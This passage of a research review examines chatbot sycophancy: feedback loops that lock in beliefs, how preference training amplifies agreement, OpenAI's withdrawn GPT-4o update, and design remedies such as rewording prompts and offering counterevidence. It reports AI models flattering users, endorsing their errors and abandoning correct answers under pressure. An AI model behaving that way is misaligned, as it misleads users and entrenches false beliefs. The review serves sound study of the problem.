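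Chatbots could also entrench beliefs across a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could happen through a feedback loop. Language models learn beliefs from what people write and which replies they prefer, then repeat those beliefs to users. Users absorb them and produce more text and ratings, which developers use to train the next models. In this loop, users count the same evidence twice, because they take the AI's agreement as independent support for a belief that it learned from people like them.

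The paper's formal model has one AI and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each keeps collecting evidence that is accurate on average but contains random errors. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. What happens depends on

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose there are 100 users, the AI gives each user's beliefs a weight of 0.2, and each user gives the AI's beliefs the same weight. Evidence that adds 1 unit to one user's confidence adds 0.2 units to the AI's. The AI then adds 0.04 units to each user's confidence, or 4 units in total. After a second loop from users to the AI and back, the total is 16. The earliest evidence has been through the loop most often, so it and its random errors outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes more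 and more confident in a wrong answer.

If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, which is below the threshold of 1. Each echo is then a quarter the size of the last, and new evidence gradually leads everyone to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, since 100 users and weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But they note that people give each member's view less weight as a group grows, and the same could be true of an AI. If the AI gave each of its 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users, would also make lock-in less likely.

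The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarized those opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Opinions began in two opposing clusters and ended around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation shows that the loop can work without equations, but real people aren't copies of one model that has been told how far to trust an authority.

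### Falling diversity after new GPT versions

Qiu and colleagues studied real use in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over about a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on morality, politics and religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The loop alone doesn't explain this difference. The researchers could test three of the site's switches to a new version of a model. By the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six estimates pointed toward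 less diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant.

The argument for a causal link is that most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt turn on the day of a switch probably has something to do with the new version. This is reasonable, though news events or a change in who was using the site could coincide with a switch. A bigger difficulty is that the new version may refuse different requests, write in a different style or be better at certain tasks. Any of these could change what people ask, and so reduce diversity without any loop through the training data. One test would be to release a version trained on no new human data. If the loop explains the falls, diversity shouldn't fall after that release.

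### More extreme or more alike

A chatbot that tells every user they are right should push their opinions apart, which is what people usually fear from sycophancy. Lock-in is almost the opposite, since a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer should bring their opinions together. If four people rated a claim about remote work from 1 to 7, their ratings should spread out after using the first chatbot and move closer together after using the second.

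| | Ratings | Average extremity | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| The assistant echoes each person | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| The assistant gives everyone a moderate answer | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The assistant gives everyone a one-sided answer | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

The lock-in simulations resembled the last row, with people growing both more alike and more extreme. Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots nudge people toward the centre is closer to the third row. A population could become entrenched either way, since people who all hold the same moderate view also have nobody to challenge it.

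*The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests that giving each user a personalized model would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how assistants make people's writing more alike, and likewise separates whether an assistant is shared or personalized from whether it learns from its users. A company could therefore stop training on users' conversations and still have an assistant that echoes each user.

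We can't tell from the WildChat results which row of the table is closest to reality, because they measure what people wrote about, not which side they took. A user arguing for abortion and a user arguing against it mention much the same concepts. Even when people's writing grows more alike, their ideas may not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared code submitted to programming contests. The wording of the code had become more similar, but there was no sign that the approaches to the problems had. Similarly, two people might both pick up a chatbot's phrase about "informal feedback" and still disagree about whether young employees should work from home.

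## How training produces agreement and how it can reduce it

Chatbots agree with users partly because developers train them on people's choices between answers, and those choices slightly favour agreement. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. Researchers have found several ways to reduce that tendency, but they have tested nearly all of them only on what models write, not on what users come to believe.

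### How a small preference grows

A language model first learns to continue text, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Preference training usually comes next and has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant can depart from the model it started as.

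Suppose a user writes that remote work harms young employees, and the assistant has two possible answers, one that agrees and one that calls the evidence mixed. In the most common type of reward model, the difference between their scores is

reward gap = ln(share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer ÷ share who prefer the other)

If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when training strikes the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty. For two answers, their formula becomes

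final odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

If the assistant starts with even odds of agreeing and the penalty weight is 0.1, training raises those odds to 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The assistant goes from agreeing half the time to agreeing 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the other answer.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Final rate of agreement, penalty weight 1 | Final rate of agreement, penalty weight 0.1 |
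|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

As the first row shows, the same process can almost eliminate agreement if raters lean slightly the other way. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed in only 1 of 10,000 answers, the 60% preference would raise that to about 58 in 10,000. Real training only approximates the best balance, and real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length.

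Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and rarer on the others.

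### What raters prefer

The early evidence that people tend to choose answers that agree with them came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

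The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and scored replies to them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a correction 95% of the time. This comparison was lopsided, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

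Using this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback and repeat users' mistakes during training. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring answers from an earlier model, those answers repeated mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so preference training can't have been its only cause.

Later work found a smaller and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used.

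| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third, so the 60% in the worked example is realistic for some data. But much of this preference came from cases where the user's claim was valid and agreeing was the right response. Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong, and in those cases the results differed between collections. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly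 favoured the less agreeable one. Who does the rating, and what the developer asks them to judge, may matter as much as any general human preference for flattery.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that people who rate answers to their own messages may favour answers that match what they already believe. If so, hiring other people to do the rating should reduce sycophancy, except where the raters share the user's misconception.

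Language models can also do the rating, and their instructions can reward agreement by accident. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers asked Claude to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then picked 20 such qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasized each quality or its opposite. The resulting models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the criteria emphasized the quality, and in 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. Among 20 qualities chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

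*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree about what makes chatbots agree with users. It compares 13 versions of small open models, from those that had only learned to continue text to the finished assistants. Even the earliest versions shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the question, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But they mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason, while all the later versions gave way more often. Preference training may therefore do more to make an assistant back down than to make it defer to the opinion in a user's first message. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the same may not be true of opinions.

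### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

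OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

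Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

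Afterwards, the company said it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user ratings were good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. The company had initially explained, in a statement quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

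### Changing what the model learns from

The most direct remedy is to collect better preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends using a wider range of raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. The researchers only examined existing choices and did not train a model on rebalanced data. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a better reward model could help. On the hardest misconceptions, they used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic with Claude 2's reward model, and about 25% with an ideal one that always favoured the truth.

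Removing sycophantic examples from training data may not keep a model from becoming sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied preference data written by pairs of "teacher" models. The larger the gap in sycophancy between the two teachers, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become, even though each example looked neutral. Filtering out suspicious examples solved the problem only when the researchers discarded much of the data. Developers who generate their data this way may need to test the teachers for sycophancy, since they can't find it by reading the examples. This study, too, measured only the models' replies.

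Another approach is to train models on synthetic examples in which the truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. For instance, the examples might pair the same sum with one user who thinks the answer is right and another who thinks it is wrong, and teach the model to give both the same verdict. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), Wei and others significantly reduced sycophancy on new questions this way. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model given the user's wrong suggestion to answer like one given only the question.

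The training examples need to include users who are right, or the model may learn that users are always wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore uses every question twice, once with a user who suggests a wrong answer and once with a user who suggests the right one. The model is rewarded for disagreeing in the first case and agreeing in the second. All of this work concerns model outputs, mostly on questions with a correct answer.

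### Penalizing agreement

Developers can also change the reward. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing answer's score would close the gap, and the assistant would keep agreeing half the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. *A Few Bad Neurons* describes an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and used them to adjust its scores. Selecting answers by the adjusted scores made several open models less sycophantic.

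Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts: resistance to pressure, use of the evidence provided, consistency, factual correctness and avoiding agreement for its own sake. Across five models, this cut by up to 17 points the tendency to adopt an answer the user suggested. The test came from outside the training material, so the models hadn't just memorized how to pass it. Again, nobody measured whether people who talked to these models ended up with different beliefs.

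Penalties for agreement are hard to apply to opinions. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only when the user is wrong, which nobody can establish for most opinions. A program that detects agreement must also recognize indirect forms, such as a one-sided list of facts. If it penalizes only statements like "You're right", training could produce an assistant that stops praising users' opinions but keeps supplying arguments for them. That would be a poor result, because the experiments on political opinions found that one-sided facts hardened people's views more than validation did.

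### Written principles and tests before release

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that stating goals wasn't enough without strong tests. In its account, the company doesn't estimate how much the document changes ChatGPT's replies, let alone users' beliefs. Written principles can also backfire when they become grading criteria, as the criteria for social harmony did, so a company that wants a supportive assistant has to say that support includes correcting people.

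A test catches only the kind of sycophancy it measures, as the conflicting results for Gemini showed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues note that it remained substantially sycophantic in ELEPHANT, the test of personal advice. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, saw no noticeable increase between models from 2024 and later ones, so the trend may also depend on the test.

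Reply length can also change a test's results. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that had no room to finish reasoning seemed to have a single tendency to change their answers when challenged. Making them less likely to abandon correct answers also made them less likely to fix wrong ones. When they had room to reason, the two behaviors were no longer linked, and objections led to more corrections than new mistakes. The paper recommends letting models reply in full and reporting both how often they fix wrong answers and how often they abandon correct ones.

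These tests measure a chatbot's replies, and company trials with users typically measure approval, so neither shows whether a new version entrenches beliefs. A developer could find out by adding a control group that doesn't use the chatbot to its trials and measuring everyone's opinions and how certain they are.

### When less agreement makes a model stubborn

An assistant that never gives way to users would also be a poor guide to the truth, because users are sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected without evidence, and how often they corrected a wrong one when given real evidence. They then trained four small models to resist objections, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama 3.1, on a fact-checking test.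 It gives two figures for accepting evidence, one for evidence presented as a reference note and one for evidence presented as the user's own claim.

| What the training taught | Change in giving way to objections | Change in accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To resist objections | −32.9 points | −53.7 and −48.9 points |
| To do both | −26.4 points | +0.9 and +9.7 points |

Training for both solved the problem in this case, but each of the four models still had at least one test, out of four, on which the two abilities didn't improve together. The trade-off isn't inevitable either. On questions about obscure people and works, training Llama 3.1 only to resist objections also made it better at accepting evidence. The same training made a fourth model, Qwen3, give way more often on every test. Qwen3 had seldom given way before, so training that helps a very sycophantic model may harm one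 that is already fairly firm.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) similarly found that models trained on examples of rejecting users' errors accepted only 27–47% of valid corrections. A method that rewarded the model for better reasoning raised the acceptance rate to 65–80% and still reduced sycophancy.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it evasive. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), this instruction reduced the rate at which models adopted users' errors by up to 6.5 points in some settings. But it also made DeepSeek and Doubao, with reasoning switched off, uncertain about roughly 21% of the answers they had been getting right. An evasive reply may be little better than agreement for someone with a false belief, since it gives them no clear reason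 to reconsider.

### Whether users want more agreement

Developers have less reason to use any of these remedies if users prefer sycophantic assistants. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no added instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the one with no added instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

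In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

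This is also one of the few studies to measure how a less sycophantic assistant affects beliefs, though it changed the assistant's instructions rather than its training. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. Participants who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary one to become less confident. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

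The table sets this result beside those of the earlier studies, which offered people different alternatives.

| Study | What people compared | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | An agreeable chatbot and one that disagreed | The agreeable one |
| Cheng and colleagues | An agreeable chatbot and a critical one | The agreeable one, which they also trusted more |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot | The sycophantic one, chosen by 54.6% |
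| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one | Neither |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary, an objective and two sycophantic chatbots | Any of the others over the objective one |

People disliked chatbots that challenged them or withheld validation, but they didn't prefer ones that agreed more than an ordinary assistant does. If this holds in the market, a company gains little by making its assistant more sycophantic but may lose users by making it much less so. Competition would then tend to keep sycophancy near its current level rather than push it steadily upward.

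The GPT-4o update is a partial exception, since it was more sycophantic than the previous version and the people who tried it seemed to like it. But they may have liked something else about it, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information.

First impressions may also differ from what people want after months of use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected online discussions in which some ChatGPT users welcomed its support and even found it therapeutic. Others complained that its feedback was worthless because ChatGPT would validate anything, and some lost motivation when they realized their confidence came from flattery. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, but users who haven't noticed the flattery have no reason to complain about it.

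## Design choices in the conversation

A developer can also leave the trained model alone and instead change the wording of the message it receives, the instructions for its reply, or what it remembers about the user. These changes are cheaper than retraining. They are also easier to test on people, because researchers only have to give each group of participants a different version of a chatbot. There is therefore much better evidence about how a chatbot's replies affect beliefs than about how its training does.

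### Rewording the user's message

A user who writes that remote work is bad for young employees gives the assistant an opinion to agree with, but a user who asks "Is remote work bad for young employees?" does not. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much this difference matters in *Ask Don't Tell*. They rewrote each of 40 yes/no questions on debatable subjects as ten statements, some of them plain claims and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two models then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

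Replies to questions scored close to zero, while those to statements scored higher, especially when the user expressed a belief or a conviction. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University whose group also studies users' phrasing, told the Associated Press (2026) that models are more sycophantic when users are more emphatic.

The low scores for questions result partly from the test's design, since a reply can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't given an opinion. A more informative test lets users state their opinions as usual and has the software reword them as questions. Dubois and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model reworded the user's statement as a question and then answered that question. In the other, a separate model reworded the statement and passed on only the question, so the model that answered never saw the user's statement. The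 percentages in the table are derived from the paper's statistical estimates.

| Change | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The same model turns the statement into a question | 62% |
| A separate model turns the statement into a question | 81% |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic.

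These relative reductions are large, but the problem was fairly mild, since the median reply scored only 1 out of 15. The tests also used single messages about health, relationships and hobbies, and nobody measured what users came to believe. Rewording the remote-work user's message as a yes/no question removes their reason, that nobody learns a trade from a video call, so the reply may never address it. Some questions are also still one-sided, such as "Why is remote work so bad for young employees?"

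To reduce a chatbot's bias toward its user in a quarrel, a designer can hide which of the two people is asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 60 disputes, always giving the model both people's accounts in full. When the model could put the case to a copy of itself that didn't know which person was the user, its decisions matched those of a model that had never known. This might help with the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, but real users usually give only their own account, so the model would still lack the other person's even if it didn't know who was asking.

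Hiding the user's opinion also makes sense in theory, since the sycophantic chatbot in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* couldn't have chosen examples to fit the user's guess if it hadn't been given that guess. But models may still infer the user's opinion, as they seemed to when they answered anonymous political questions as if a progressive had asked them.

Researchers usually run such tests by sending messages directly to a model, not through the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two routes in 56 conversations with ChatGPT and found large differences in how the models behaved, so a fix that works in one may not work in the other. Rewording also does not remove the model's tendency to agree. Myra Cheng told the Associated Press that companies might have to retrain their systems to do that.

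### Giving people evidence against their view

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds trying to talk some of them out of the theory by responding to their specific evidence. The others talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

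Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants in the first experiment showed no significant rebound after ten days or after two months. Belief fell less among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, but still by about 6 points more than in the control group.

Follow-up studies have extended the result. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the conversations work on beliefs tied to prejudice.

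In *Just the Facts*, the most useful follow-up for designers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
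| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot without evidence still told people that their theory was false, so disagreement alone did little to weaken beliefs. Validation alone similarly did little to strengthen them in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues. The experiment may have missed smaller differences between the versions, because it could reliably detect only changes that removed more than half of the effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

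Popular conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a well-informed chatbot had plenty of evidence against them in these conversations. Most discussions of opinions lack this advantage. For example, the chatbot would have less evidence against the claim that remote work harms young employees, which is partly true.

### Ways of disagreeing about politics

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) asked 1,035 Americans for their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine, then had GPT-4o-mini argue against each person's most extreme view. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another hedged its claims, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. A control group instead talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

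Both versions made people's views less extreme than in the control group, by 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 for the receptive one, or about 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. Views in the control group seem to have become less extreme too, by roughly 0.4 points in the second of the two experiments. This is probably because the researchers picked the topic on which each person had given their most extreme answer, and people who give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made the chatbots look more than twice as effective as they were.

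The chatbot's manner did not affect how extreme users' views were, but it did affect how they felt about their opponents. Users of the receptive chatbot felt 0.55 standard deviations warmer toward people who disagreed with them than users of the blunt one did. They were also more willing to talk to such people (by 0.29 standard deviations) and agreed more with statements such as "I am open to information that might change my view." Agreement with these statements comes close to measuring how hard a belief is to revise, although saying you are open to new information is easier than changing your mind when you get it. The researchers took all these measurements straight after the chat.

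In another experiment, disagreement didn't moderate people's opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People's own positions ended up about equally extreme in all four groups.

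The conversations changed how participants saw the parties, particularly when a supposed opponent agreed with them. These participants ended up with a gap in warmth between the two parties that was 5.3 points smaller than among people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, from an initial average of 47.5. They also saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue, from an initial 49.5. Talking to a disagreeing member of their own party had similar but smaller effects, which came partly from people feeling colder toward their own side.

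This result is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agreeable chatbots left people more extreme than disagreeable ones did. The party labels may have made the chatbot's arguments easier to dismiss as partisan. Kim and colleagues also had no control group that discussed another topic, so they couldn't have detected a shift that all four groups shared.

At least a month later, 1,627 of the participants answered again, and almost all of the differences between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. However, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that a chatbot moved Americans toward more moderate views on support for Ukraine, and that the effect remained after a month. In Walter's second experiment, people paid to persuade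 and a fixed text worked about as well as the chatbot. Together with the single-message result for conspiracy beliefs, this suggests that an assistant doesn't have to argue with users at length, because one good paragraph of contrary evidence may produce most of the effect.

A chatbot's manner may also carry over into people's conversations with each other. After using the chatbots in the study by Song and colleagues, participants discussed the same question by text with a research assistant who took the other side. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with the assistant in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. So there was no sign that being agreed with had made them more combative. They may have picked up the chatbot's habit of saying "I agree" without becoming more open to persuasion. The study was small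 and used an obsolete model, GPT-3.5, so its results are only suggestive.

### Memory and personalization

Rewording a message hides the user's opinion from the model only if the assistant hasn't saved that opinion elsewhere. Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. Suppose one saves the fact that a user thinks remote work harms young employees. A month later, the user asks how many days a week new graduates should spend in the office. The question is neutral, but the model receives the saved note along with it and may pick arguments to match. The user has probably forgotten the earlier chat and takes the answer as independent support for their view, even though that view may have shaped the answer.

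Old conversations could have a similar effect. If the assistant has access to a conversation from last month in which it called the user's view perceptive, it may stay consistent with that assessment, as the chatbots in the delusion logs did with their earlier messages.

But knowing more about someone can also help an assistant disagree with them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models personal context, such as a user's personality, preferences or earlier conversations, and tested them on five sets of problems involving advice, moral judgments and debates. The context generally made replies more emotionally validating and deferential, but its effect on their substance depended on the model's role. Personalized models acting as advisers were more likely to challenge users' assumptions,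 while those acting as social peers abandoned their own position more often when the user objected.

One possible explanation is that an adviser can check the user's claims against personal details. If the assistant knows that the user manages three graduates who work from home, it can ask how those three are getting on. In a friendly debate, the model may mainly use the same details to infer what the user would like to hear. Kelley and Riedl found that neither the extra text nor demographic information alone could account for the effects. This fits the MIT finding that models mirrored people more only when the models could infer those people's views.

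Developers could let an assistant remember practical facts, such as someone's job, but not their opinions. They could also have it act as an adviser whenever a user raises a contested question. Kelley and Riedl's results make both ideas plausible, but the study measured only what models wrote, not how users' beliefs changed.

### Three other replies to the remote-work user

In the exchange that opened the first section, the assistant called the user's view perceptive and added two more arguments for it. It could have replied in other ways.

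A chatbot could check that it has understood the user: "So you think junior staff learn less at home because they pick up so much of a job by being around people who already do it. Have I got that right?" This repeats the view without approving of it or adding support. Research on good listeners suggests that such a reply might make people less extreme, but Verplanck's experiment suggests that it might also lead them to state the view more often. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot always gave counterarguments as well, so their experiments can't show what listening does by itself. This reply probably does little harm, though it may not help much either.

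The chatbot could add the best case against the user's view: "You think junior staff learn less at home because they can't watch experienced colleagues. The strongest argument against that is that remote jobs are open to young people who can't afford to live near the office, and who might otherwise not get that experience at all. Some firms also schedule the mentoring that used to happen by chance." A real reply should also cite any good studies and explain how far they apply to the user's industry. This version has the best evidence. Counterarguments reduced extremity in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, evidence accounted for the effect in *Just the Facts*, and decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The paraphrase at the start probably adds little to the change in opinion, but it may make the user more willing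 to continue.

The assistant could also ask what would change the user's mind: "Suppose graduates at fully remote firms turned out to be promoted as fast as those in offices. Would that change your view, or would you want to see something else?" To answer, the user has to say what the claim predicts, and the assistant learns what evidence to look for. This option has the least experimental support of the three. The closest evidence is that people's views became less extreme when they had to explain how a policy would work, but not when they only gave reasons for supporting it. *Just the Facts* also found no significant difference between belief ratings given before and after people set out their evidence. A question that only invites users to defend their view is therefore unlikely to help.

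An assistant could combine these replies over several messages by checking what the user means, asking what evidence would matter to them, and then providing it.

### When the user is right

An assistant that always gives the other side will sometimes talk people out of a correct belief. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, 60% of the facts about a vaccine point toward safety, and each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. With those numbers, a user who starts at even odds and hears ten typical facts, six for safety and four against, should reach odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If the chatbot instead gives five facts on each side, all of them true, the user stays at 50% and doesn't learn that most of the facts favor safety.

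A balanced answer should therefore give a fair sample of the evidence, which often favors one side. Fair sampling also worked in the number-rule experiment, where random examples helped people far more than examples picked to contradict them. Turning a user's statement into a question helps here because the assistant can still answer "yes". Hruschka and Appel chose issues on which compromise is reasonable. They argue on moral grounds that moderating people's views isn't a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise undemocratic.

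### Whether users would leave

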